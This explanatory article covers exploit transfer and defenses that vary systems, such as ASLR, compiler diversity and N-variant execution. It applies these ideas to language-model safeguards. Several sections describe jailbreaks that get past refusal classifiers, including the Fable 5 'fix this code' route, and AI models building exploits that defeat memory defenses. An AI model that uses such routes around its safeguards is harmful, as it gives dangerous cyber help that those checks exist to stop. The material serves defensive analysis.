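# Diversified and moving-target defenses against transferable exploits

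## Why can one exploit work everywhere, and what can a defender vary?

In computer security, an exploit is an input or procedure that makes a system do something its defenses are meant to prevent. Exploits depend on details of the system they attack, and most systems exist in many identical copies. For example, one operating system may run on hundreds of millions of phones, one code library may be used in thousands of programs, and one language model may answer all of a company's customers. Researchers say an exploit transfers when it was built against one system and also works on another. Transfer between identical copies is close to certain because they share the details the exploit depends on.

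Diversified defenses make copies of a system differ, so an attacker has to start over on each one. Moving-target defenses change a system over time or at random, so what an attacker has learned becomes outdated. Software engineers have used both for decades, and developers of language models now face much the same problem.

Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw that became public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their own activity. Developers had built Log4j into a very large number of products. An attacker who could get a vulnerable program to record a certain kind of text could run code on the machine. The attacker didn't need to study each product separately, because they all contained the same faulty component.

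For language models, the exploit is usually a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged, so the two models shared a weakness even though they were not identical. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result, was 98 to 100% in every domain tested, even for attackers with little skill.

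An exploit that transfers lowers the attacker's cost per success, because the cost of finding it is spread over every place it works. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken for less than $300 each, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the tests. If someone spends $300 on a jailbreak and a thousand people copy it, the cost per user is thirty cents. In general, if finding an exploit costs F and it works in N places, each success costs F/N plus the cost of using it. Better safeguards make each success more expensive by raising F, and varying the defenses aims to do so by reducing N.

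F can rise only so far. Resilient Cyber's 2026 practitioner essay *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers also expect some jailbreaks to succeed, and how far each one spreads is a separate question.

### Safeguards, and two meanings of "universal"

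A safeguard is any component that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers usually run several at once.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read the user's input, the model's output or both, and block exchanges that look harmful. Probes also look for signs of harm, but they read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working on a request. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described a design in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. This design adds about 1% to the computation required. Account monitoring works more slowly, by searching records of past use for patterns of misuse. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days for this purpose, a policy that, according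 to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, has real downsides for its relationship with customers.

People call a jailbreak "universal" in two different senses. It may work for many requests, or it may work on many models.

Developers normally mean the first sense. In one test of an early classifier system, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden queries and asked for a single jailbreak that would get all ten answered, but nobody found one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's first months as an example of one that succeeded. Users could attach it to almost any question about hacking, weapons or sexual content, and the model would answer. Even this sense has degrees, since a jailbreak may work throughout one domain but not in others.

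Jailbreaks can be more or less universal, and the difference matters when reading a developer's claims. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. But according to Anthropic's own documentation for the model, cited by CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, agent-style work within days. Both reports can be right if the institute's jailbreak gave access to only part of what the safeguards protect.

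The second sense is transfer, where one jailbreak works on many models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that then worked directly on frontier systems. An attacker who can do this can test jailbreaks privately, without being monitored or risking the loss of an account. The two senses are independent, so how much a jailbreak unlocks on one model doesn't determine whether it works on others.

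### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a single reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5, a widely used model, offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released it on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. That model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave only a small group of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The public got Fable 5 with strong safeguards, including classifiers that diverted suspicious requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

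Researchers at Amazon found a way around them, which Katie Moussouris described in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's invitation. Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code, and they then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same route to look for weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. In one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

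On June 12 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

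The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. A source close to the company denied that the chief executive had refused. Anthropic called the technique narrow. It tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration.

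The public technical evidence favors the narrow reading. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest, and from Moussouris, who also signed an open letter against the controls. But the claim of full access comes from unnamed officials, and Albergotti's own source said suspected Chinese access to Mythos was a further motive for the order. The length of the shutdown is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

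Every user of Fable 5 faced the same safeguards, so anyone who learned the technique could have used it. This uniformity also helped with the fix, because one new classifier protected all users at once. Whether variation would have helped is less clear. Security engineers distinguish implementation-level flaws from semantic flaws. An implementation-level flaw depends on how a system works inside, so another build may lack it. A semantic flaw lies in what the designers want the system to do or allow, so every faithful build shares it. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to fix bugs, so even ten differently trained classifiers would all have had to classify requests for repairs.

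Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. The retrained classifier did block the technique, which suggests that part of the problem was the old classifier's decision boundary. But it also produced more false refusals, which weaken the model for defenders as she predicted.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The dispute had no agreed measure of severity. In July Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four axes. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and ease of weaponization measures how little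 effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Breadth and discoverability concern how far a jailbreak can spread.

Breadth measures how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. A general one lets an attacker hit many targets and is more likely to cover every step of an attack that needs several. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is public, or so easy to find that it is effectively public, gets the maximum score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0. If a jailbreak scores high on both, other attackers can easily obtain it and use it for their own purposes.

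Assessors may raise the final level above the one set by the total, for instance when no quick repair exists, but may not lower it. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring at CJS-0, however broad or public the technique is. In the draft's Log4Shell example, a jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021 would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same output today would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

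This rule does little to settle the June dispute, because the government and Anthropic disagreed over capability gain, and the scale can't produce a rating until that question is answered. In an essay, Resilient Cyber objects that the same jailbreak matters far less in a customer-service chatbot than in a model with autonomous access to production systems, a difference the four axes do not capture. It also doubts that a scale run by the companies it applies to would earn much trust. There are alternatives to Anthropic's scale. CNAS had already suggested its own axes in June, including "diffusion", or how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, and in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also proposed a rating system, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

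### What a defender can vary

Once a jailbreak is posted on a forum, the defender can do little to stop people from finding it, but can still influence whether it works for them. The defender can do this with variants, which are versions of a program or safeguard that do the same job but differ internally.

Under per-account assignment, the defender randomly picks a variant for each user or deployment and keeps it fixed. If a jailbreak beats only one of eight equally likely variants, it will work for about one in eight people who try it, and retrying on the same account won't help the rest. But they can open new accounts, and would need eight on average, so the strength of the protection depends largely on how hard it is to get new accounts.

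A defender can vary a defense over time through rotation, which replaces the variant in use on a schedule or after a trigger, such as the report of a new jailbreak. Anthropic did this in June when it replaced its classifier, with the model offline in the meantime. Rotation helps only if the old jailbreak fails against the new variant, and only if the new variant arrives before the attacker has made much use of that jailbreak.

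**Single requests.** Per-query randomization draws a fresh variant for every request. The attacker cannot predict which variant will answer, but can try again. With the same eight variants, each attempt has a one in eight chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74%. Engineers measure this unpredictability in bits of entropy, where n bits means 2^n equally likely values. Eight variants give only three bits, while memory address randomization in ordinary software can use far more. However, extra attempts give monitoring more to detect, and a jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower for ease of weaponization on Anthropic's scale.

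People refine jailbreaks by watching which attempts fail. CNAS reports that in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a method that improves its attacks using only a model's outward responses. A defender can vary what an attacker learns by withholding or delaying this feedback, but honest users then lose it too. Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks a request.

All of these figures depend on the jailbreak working on one variant and failing on the other seven. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack against it, will look for a jailbreak that works on all eight. If one exists and is easy to find, the attacker's chance of success rises from one in eight to certainty, so the variants add no protection.

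## How does randomizing memory addresses stop a copied exploit?

Operating systems already use far more than eight variants. Each time a program starts, most of them place its parts at random positions in memory. Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* describes this technique, address space layout randomization (ASLR), as one of the most widely deployed protections of its kind. Its strength can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and attackers have been testing it for more than twenty years.

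### Why an exploit needs addresses

A running program keeps its code and data in memory, where every byte has a numbered address. Many C and C++ programs fail to check whether input fits the space set aside for it. If an attacker sends too much, the excess overwrites adjacent memory. This is a buffer overflow, the classic form of memory corruption. Nearby memory often holds a return address, which determines where the processor continues when the current function ends. An attacker who overwrites it can choose what the machine runs next, but must supply the correct address.

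In early attacks, the number pointed to code that the attacker had just sent. Operating systems then began to make each region of memory either writable or executable, never both, so injected code would no longer run. Attackers switched to code already in memory, usually in the C standard library, which every Unix program loads. To use it, they need the address of a library function. Without randomization, that address is the same on every machine with the same build, so an attacker can look it up on a private copy and hard-code it into the exploit. *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization* (Wollman and Hastings, 2026) describes this situation in OSv, a minimal operating system for cloud services. OSv's memory layouts were nearly identical from one instance to the next, which made exploits repeatable until Wollman and Hastings added random placement.

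The PaX project, which hardened the Linux kernel, introduced address space layout randomization (ASLR) in 2001 to make the fixed addresses in exploits useless. When a program starts, the system shifts three areas of memory, each as a block and by its own random offset. These areas hold the program's own code and data, its libraries, and the stack, which contains the return addresses. The program still runs normally because the system calculates the correct addresses while loading it. A copied exploit still contains the old address, which now points to the wrong place, so the program will most likely crash. PaX's design document describes the crash as a second benefit because it makes the failed attack detectable.

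### The arithmetic of guessing

If the memory layout has n bits of entropy, one blind guess succeeds with probability 2^-n. After a wrong guess, the attacker's chances depend on whether the layout stays the same.

If the memory layout stays the same between guesses, the attacker can rule out each position that failed. With 2^n equally likely positions, finding the correct one takes (2^n + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 2^(n-1). If the system draws a new layout after every guess, ruling out positions doesn't help. Each guess succeeds with probability 2^-n, and the average is 2^n guesses. The chance of success within x guesses is x/2^n for a fixed layout and 1 − (1 − 2^-n)^x for one that changes after every guess.

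Constantly re-randomizing the addresses doubles the attacker's work, just as one extra bit of entropy would. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) derived this limit in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* and pointed out that re-randomizing more than once between two guesses adds no protection.

PaX randomized 16 bits of each library's address on 32-bit PCs. It could not randomize the 12 bits that mark a position within a memory page, because a page is the smallest block the system can move, and it left the top four bits fixed so that large blocks of memory would still fit. The remaining 16 bits allow 65,536 positions. If the layout stays fixed, an attacker finds the right position after about 32,768 guesses on average and 65,536 at most. If the system randomizes the layout again after each guess, the attacker has only a 63% chance of success within 65,536 guesses.

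The same 16 bits give much better protection against an attacker who tries each of many machines once. One blind guess against each of a million machines would compromise about 15 of them (1,000,000/65,536), whereas an exploit with a correct constant would have compromised all million. But if every machine allows a thousand guesses, the attacker can compromise about 15,000.

### Breaking Apache in 216 seconds

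Shacham and colleagues tested how long 16 bits of address randomness would withstand guessing in practice. They ran the Apache web server on a Linux machine with PaX and added a buffer overflow modeled on a real one in an Oracle module. A second machine on the same local network sent the guesses.

Apache handles connections in child processes, which inherit the memory layout of their parent. When a wrong guess crashed a child, the parent started another with the same layout, so the attacker could rule out positions already tried. The attacker could also tell whether a guess was right, because a wrong guess closed the connection at once while a correct one left it hanging. Over ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines this kind of randomization did little more than slow down worms, which are programs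 that spread from machine to machine by themselves.

Brad Spengler, whose grsecurity project distributed PaX, objected that the conditions were unrealistic and ideal for the attacker. His message survives in a reply by Eren (2004) on the security mailing list Dailydave. The attack ran over a local network, while connections over the internet would take about a hundred times longer to set up. Apache was configured to allow 150 simultaneous connections, and its stack happened to contain a value that meant the attacker did not have to guess another 24 bits.

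The network objection matters less than the stack contents, since the whole attack would finish in six hours even if it ran a hundred times slower. At the test's rate of about 150 guesses a second, an attacker who had to find both secrets at once, 40 bits in all, would need more than a century. Finding them one at a time would take a little over a day. The result therefore holds for this flaw in this server, but is weaker evidence about flaws that require more addresses.

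They also disagreed about crashes. PaX's document recommends combining ASLR with a mechanism that detects and reacts to crashes, which PaX itself did not include. Spengler thought that fewer than five crashes should be enough to raise the alarm, and that the crash records could then reveal the flaw the attacker had kept secret. Shacham and colleagues had already argued that a server that shuts down after crashes is easy to knock offline on purpose, and cited an estimate that downtime cost Amazon about $180,000 an hour. Blocking the sender fails if the guesses come from thousands of hijacked computers. If the alarm goes off at ten crashes a minute, an attacker can avoid it by making nine guesses a minute and still find a 16-bit secret in about two and a half days. Spengler answered that stolen credit card numbers cost a company more than an hour offline does. When entropy is this low, the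 defense depends on someone being willing to pay for reacting to failed guesses.

### Entropy on recent systems

Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit processors to make addresses too hard to guess by providing at least 40 random bits. Actual systems provide fewer. Programs on common Intel-type machines can use only 47 of the 64 address bits, and 12 of those give the position within a page, which leaves at most 35 to randomize.

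*The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) measured how many bits of randomness remain in practice by recording where the parts of a test program landed in memory over millions of starts and thousands of reboots. The times in the table follow from the formulas above and the study's assumption of 300 guesses per second.

| System and memory area | Entropy | New layout | Average time to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
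| Linux, program code | 28.8 bits | every program start | 18 days |
| Linux 6.4, libraries over 2 MB | 19.0 bits | every program start | 29 minutes |
| Windows 11, libraries | 19.0 bits | every reboot | 14 minutes |
| Windows 11, program code | 17.0 bits | every reboot | under 4 minutes |
| macOS 13 on Apple's M1 chip, program code | 11.6 bits | every program start | 10 seconds |

Large Linux libraries used to have 28.8 bits of randomness as well. In 2022, kernel developers changed how Linux places large files in memory to improve speed, and unintentionally removed nearly ten of those bits. The change affected the C standard library, the one attackers want most. Ubuntu has raised its randomization setting in response.

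The researchers checked the figure by exploiting a known flaw in an old version of sudo, a program that grants administrator rights. They ran the exploit 500 times on Linux 6.4. It needed 555,765 guesses on average, close to the 2^19 = 524,288 that the formula predicts when the memory layout is randomized again at every start. A single run took 33 minutes on average, and eight runs in parallel took four minutes.

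Even these entropy figures can overstate the protection. An attacker who can fill a large stretch of memory with copies of the same data only has to guess the address of one copy. *The Illusion of Randomness* describes a Linux case in which this reduced the entropy from more than 24 bits to about 12, which an attacker can guess in 14 seconds.

### One leaked address

ASLR shifts each area of memory as a block, so distances within an area never change. If one library function always sits 5,000 bytes after another, an attacker who learns the earlier function's address can add 5,000 to find the later one without guessing. A single leaked address therefore removes all of that area's entropy, whether it was 16 bits or 40.

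Leaks usually come from flaws that let an attacker read memory rather than write to it. PaX's document warned that such bugs, which few people considered serious at the time, might become useful against ASLR. *HAVE* (2026) tested exploits against increasingly hardened copies of a system. Full randomization, together with a related protection, cut the success rate of a simple overflow exploit from 100% to zero in 100 trials (the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%). An exploit for a flaw that also reveals an address still succeeded 33% of the time.

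A leaked address in one area of memory can also help an attacker find another area. On Linux, the program's code and its heap, the area for working data, each have 28.8 bits of entropy, but the distance between them has only 13, according to *The Illusion of Randomness*. An attacker who knows an address in the heap therefore has about 8,000 possible positions for the code to try, which takes half a minute at 300 guesses per second.

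By 2016, leaks were so common that Oikonomopoulos, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, in *Poking Holes in Information Hiding*, no longer considered ASLR a strong defense by itself. Newer defenses still relied on it to hide a small region of sensitive data in a huge address space. The researchers assumed an attacker who could read and write memory but did not know where this region was. They found it by making a server request large blocks of memory and observing whether each request succeeded, which revealed the sizes of the gaps between occupied areas. Each well-chosen request rules out half of the remaining positions, so finding a 28-bit secret takes roughly 28 requests, compared with 134 million blind guesses on average. The method causes few crashes or none, so a crash detector has little to detect.

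Leaks also let exploits transfer again. ASLR stops a copied exploit that relies on fixed addresses, but if the exploit starts by reading an address on the target and calculates the others from it, it works on every copy, however each is laid out.

Re-randomizing the layout helps more against leaks than against guesses, as Shacham and colleagues acknowledged, because an address from an old layout is useless. The one-bit limit applies only to blind guessing. However, the layout has to change before the attacker uses the leaked address. PaX considered it infeasible to move a program while it runs, so re-randomizing doesn't stop an attacker who leaks an address and uses it in the same run. On Windows and macOS, libraries keep their positions until the next reboot, and an address learned from one program can help against another.

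### AI-written exploits and hardware tags

In 2026 language models began to write exploits that get past these defenses. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April, attacked the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which has its own form of ASLR. A flaw that allowed writing to memory was of little use while the model did not know what it would overwrite. The model therefore looked for a second flaw that leaked an address, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defenses that merely make an attack tedious, which models can overcome through persistence, from hard barriers. They count kernel ASLR as a hard barrier, but it remains one only as long as no leak turns up, and models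 are good at finding flaws.

The FreeBSD kernel does not randomize its load address, so Mythos Preview didn't need a leak to locate the kernel's code when it took over a server through a 17-year-old flaw. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that on a hardened Linux kernel, by contrast, AI agents still needed human experts at critical steps for complex flaws.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of standard defenses on a larger scale. It gave AI agents 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, first with the defenses off, and then repeated the successful cases with them on. Mythos Preview's working exploits fell from 157 to 45, and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 120 to 21. Four of the other five models dropped to zero. ASLR was only one of the defenses, so its share of the effect is unknown. Each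 agent also had only one two-hour attempt per flaw. With the defenses off and six hours available, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well past two hours.

Another benchmark, ExploitBench, directly tests whether exploits transfer by replaying the more advanced ones on several randomized memory layouts, so any exploit that contains a fixed address fails (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). Mythos Preview still gained full control of the browser's JavaScript engine for 21 of 41 flaws.

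Chip designers have also built randomness into hardware. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, attaches secret tags to small blocks of memory. The processor allows access only to requests that carry the matching tag, and a mismatch crashes the program immediately. A tag has only four bits, far less entropy than ASLR offers, so a random guess matches one time in 16. But neighboring blocks always get different tags, which stops a simple overflow into the next block, and a wrong guess elsewhere usually ends the attack.

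Like addresses, the tags have to stay secret. Researchers had shown that attackers could recover them on Google's Pixel phones by measuring tiny timing differences in the processor, and Apple designed its chips to prevent this. Apple reports that its attack team tried to rebuild real spyware exploits to work against the new protection and failed with all of them, even after swapping in newer flaws.

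In May 2026 the security company Calif reported the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on hardware with this protection enabled. Calif's experts used the model Mythos Preview to build the exploit in under a week after finding the two flaws it uses. The model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting around the new protection required human expertise. Calif withheld the technical details until Apple could release a fix, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the exploit recovers the secret tags or works without them.

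## What happens when every copy of a program is built differently?

ASLR moves each block of a program as a whole, so one leaked address reveals where everything else in the block is. A defender can also vary the code inside each block, so that no two copies of the program have the same instructions in the same places. Researchers call this automated software diversity. The idea is older than ASLR, and researchers have built working compilers for it, but vendors have rarely used it.

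### From Cohen to diversifying compilers

Fred Cohen argued for varying the copies of a program in a 1993 paper, *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*. He assumed that an attacker with full access to a machine can, given enough time, work out and disable any defense built into a program. His answer, quoted in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity* (Homescu, Jackson and colleagues, 2015), was to make attacks so complex that they are not worth carrying out. Many different sequences of instructions do the same job, so a vendor can keep rewriting a program without changing what it does. Cohen thought it most secure to do this "at the factory", with a different copy for each customer, but making those copies took more work than duplicating a single master.

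Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, compared computers to species with little genetic variety, in which one disease can spread through the whole population. Programming languages leave many details open, such as where a variable sits in memory, and compilers usually make these choices the same way every time. Forrest and colleagues proposed making them at random. They modified gcc, a widely used compiler, to add between 8 and 64 bytes of unused space, in steps of 8, to the larger items on the stack. An existing attack on a Linux printing program relied on the exact distance between an input buffer and the return address, so it failed against the padded version. The two programs they timed ran at practically the same speed as before. But each item had only eight possible amounts of padding, or three bits of entropy.

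*SoK*, a 2014 survey by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, describes many other changes that a compiler can make. The compiler can swap an instruction for an equivalent one, reorder instructions that don't depend on each other, shuffle the program's functions, or keep a value in a different register, one of the processor's few internal storage slots. Compilers make such choices anyway, normally to make the program faster. A diversifying compiler leaves some of them to a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always reproduces the same copy.

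### Idle instructions

Since operating systems stopped injected code from running, attackers have built exploits from gadgets, which are short pieces of code already in the program. Each gadget ends by jumping to the next, so the exploit is essentially a list of addresses. It works on every copy that has the same gadgets in the same places.

The simplest way to move them is to insert instructions that do nothing, called NOPs (for "no operation"). Each NOP pushes everything after it to a later address. The compiler that Homescu and colleagues built inserts NOPs at random between the real instructions, using five kinds that are one or two bytes long. With a 50% chance of a NOP before each instruction, code that follows 1,000 instructions moves by 900 bytes on average, and by within 30 bytes of that in about two-thirds of copies. This gives a single gadget only about seven bits of entropy, but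 an exploit usually needs several gadgets from different parts of the program, and the attacker has to find each one's new position.

NOPs can also destroy gadgets. Instructions on Intel-type processors vary in length, and an attacker can jump into the middle of one, so that the processor reads the same bytes as different instructions. Some gadgets exist only because the end of one instruction and the start of the next happen to form code the attacker can use. Inserting a NOP between the two instructions breaks up the gadget.

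Homescu and colleagues compared diversified programs with the originals and found that fewer than 4% of gadgets still did the same thing at the same position. Inserting NOPs before half of the instructions slowed programs by 5% on average and 23% in the worst case. Adding more NOPs doesn't always help, because a compiler that inserts one before every instruction is almost as predictable as one that inserts none. For the largest program tested, the best insertion rate was about 26%.

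Transfer depends more on how much two diversified copies have in common. Stewart (2018), in *Algorithmic Diversity for Software Security*, built 25 variants of the database program SQLite and compared all 300 possible pairs. With NOPs inserted before 5% of instructions, he found 3,706 shared gadgets, or about 12 per pair. At 50%, he found 621, or about two per pair. When he planned the NOP positions so that new variants avoided the layouts of earlier ones, the total fell to 311. An exploit that needs five or six particular gadgets would therefore almost never work unchanged on a second copy.

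Homescu and colleagues found that the gadgets shared by the most variants were at the beginning and end of the files. The compiler had linked the same ready-made startup and shutdown code into every copy, so an attacker could still rely on that code.

These counts assume that the attacker cannot see the target's own copy, but leaks can expose it, as they do with ASLR. Larsen and colleagues describe one attack that uses a browser flaw to read the program's code while it runs, then builds an exploit from the gadgets it finds. Another locates gadgets in a web server by sending guesses and observing which ones crash it. Diversifying the inside of a block forces the attacker to learn several addresses instead of one, but a flaw that leaks one address can often leak more.

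### Randomizing the instruction set

A more radical technique gives each copy of a program its own machine language. The system scrambles the program's bytes with a random key using an operation called exclusive-or, which flips a bit wherever the key contains a 1. Just before an instruction runs, the system flips the same bits back. Code that an attacker injects was never scrambled, so flipping its bits turns it into nonsense, and the program most likely crashes.

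Ordinary processors cannot unscramble instructions themselves, so software has to do it while the program runs. In tests that Larsen and colleagues collected, this made the Apache web server 62% slower, and a mail server took about 21 times as long. A later system reduced the slowdown to 17%. But the technique stops only injected code, because the program's own gadgets are scrambled with the right key and still work. Operating systems already block injected code with almost no overhead.

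### N-variant systems

Seeds, keys and memory layouts protect a program only while they stay secret, and attackers have recovered such secrets remotely. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) proposed a design that needs no secret. The server runs two variants of a program side by side. One component copies every input to both, and a monitor checks that they behave the same way.

In the simplest example, two variants of a program use separate ranges of memory, so an address that is valid in one is always invalid in the other. Both variants handle normal requests identically because those requests don't contain memory addresses. An exploit that contains a fixed address can work in only one variant. In the other, the operating system reports an illegal access, and a monitor restarts both variants from a clean state. The monitor compares the variants whenever they make a system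 call, such as to send data or write to a file, so it catches the attack before anything outside the program is affected.

When both variants run together, an attack can fail even if the attacker knows everything about them. Entropy also becomes unimportant. If a single copy used one of two memory ranges at random, an attacker would guess right half the time, but running both variants together makes the same one-bit difference enough to stop every exploit that depends on a specific memory address.

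Cox and colleagues derive this guarantee from two properties. Let S be the state of the original program, and T(S, p) its next state after input p. Each variant v has its own state S_v and next-state rule T_v, and a function C_v translates its state into the corresponding state of the original. *Normal equivalence* requires that if C_v(S_v) = S, then C_v(T_v(S_v, p)) = T(S, p) for every normal step, so the variants' states remain equivalent in ordinary use. *Detection* requires that any input that compromises one variant puts another into a state that the monitor recognizes as an alarm. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that fully proving normal equivalence is rarely feasible for real software, so they combine partial arguments with runtime checks.

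The guarantee covers only attacks that depend on the difference between the variants. Both variants share any semantic flaw, so an exploit that uses one causes no disagreement for the monitor to detect. Adding more kinds of variation can also weaken the defense. *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) reports combinations of techniques that attackers could defeat in side-by-side execution, even though each technique was safe by itself. The server also does most of its work twice, and an attacker who cannot break in may still force a shutdown. Polinsky, Martin and colleagues later designed a version for web servers that lets administrators trade some security for lower overhead.

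### The monoculture debate

In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report arguing that Microsoft's dominance had turned the world's computers into a monoculture that a single attack could bring down. They wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. AtStake, a supplier to Microsoft, fired Geer, its chief technical officer, over the report, according to *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018).

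Hernandez-Castro and Rossman used a formula from ecology to measure how uniform the market was. If product i has a market share of p_i, the effective number of products is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), which equals k when k products have equal shares. In June 2013, Windows ran on 91.5% of desktop computers, macOS on 7.2% and Linux on 1.3%, so the effective number of desktop operating systems was 1.39. The number for the 500 fastest supercomputers was even lower, at 1.27, because nearly all of them ran Linux. Since Linux is free and open, this shows that a monoculture can exist without a company holding a monopoly.

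The result depends on what counts as a different product. Counting every version of Windows and macOS separately raises the desktop figure to 3.97, but versions of the same operating system share millions of lines of code, so an exploit may well work on several of them.

One reply to Geer is that variety adds maintenance work. A company with four operating systems has to patch, configure and test all four, and its staff have to know them all. Even Forrest and colleagues, who argued for diversity, acknowledged that identical systems are easier to debug, distribute and maintain. Changing the mix regularly adds still more work. Chen, Cam and Xu (2021) simulated such changes in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* and found that scheduled changes improved a network's security only if they were frequent and widespread, which made them expensive. Changing software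 in response to detected attacks worked better in most of the settings they tried.

Another reply is that an attacker may need only one weak product. Suppose each product independently has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. A company that uses a single product has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. If it divides them equally among four products, the chance that at least one product is exploitable rises to 34% (1 − 0.9^4), while the chance of losing every machine falls to 0.01%. The expected share of machines lost is 10% in both cases. Geer's argument is therefore strong for worms, which do the most damage when they can spread everywhere, but weak for an intruder who needs just one way into the network.

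Automated diversity avoids much of this dispute. Engineers maintain one codebase, and fixing a flaw there fixes it in all future copies. Every copy has the same flaws, so diversifying does not add new weak products, but exploits have to differ between copies. Diversifying instead causes problems for the tools that vendors use to distribute and maintain software.

### Why ASLR spread and full diversification did not

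Larsen and colleagues cite an estimate that a defense has to slow programs down by less than 5 to 10% to be widely adopted. Their survey collected these measurements:

| Defense | What the tests ran | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| ASLR, 32-bit | standard benchmark | 9% |
| ASLR, 64-bit | standard benchmark | 2% |
| NOPs, mostly in rarely used code | standard benchmark | 1% |
| Code shuffled each time a program starts | standard benchmark | 1.2 to 5% |
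| Randomized instruction set | Apache web server | 62% |

Several forms of full diversification are fast enough, so speed alone doesn't explain why they stayed rare. Producing the copies is also affordable. Homescu and colleagues calculated that a million different builds of Firefox would cost between $7,020 and $13,520 at Amazon's April 2013 prices, or about one cent each.

ASLR has the advantage of keeping the file the same for every user and changing only its layout in memory. Full diversification usually changes the file itself, and several common practices depend on identical files.

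Code signing limits how a program can be diversified. A vendor signs a short fingerprint of the program, and the user's device refuses to run a file that doesn't match it. If the device rewrites the program after downloading it, this check fails. A vendor can diversify the program beforehand and sign every copy, but download servers then have to store many different files instead of one. Shuffling the code each time the program starts keeps the signature valid, but programs that shuffle a library differently can't share a single copy of it in memory, as they normally would.

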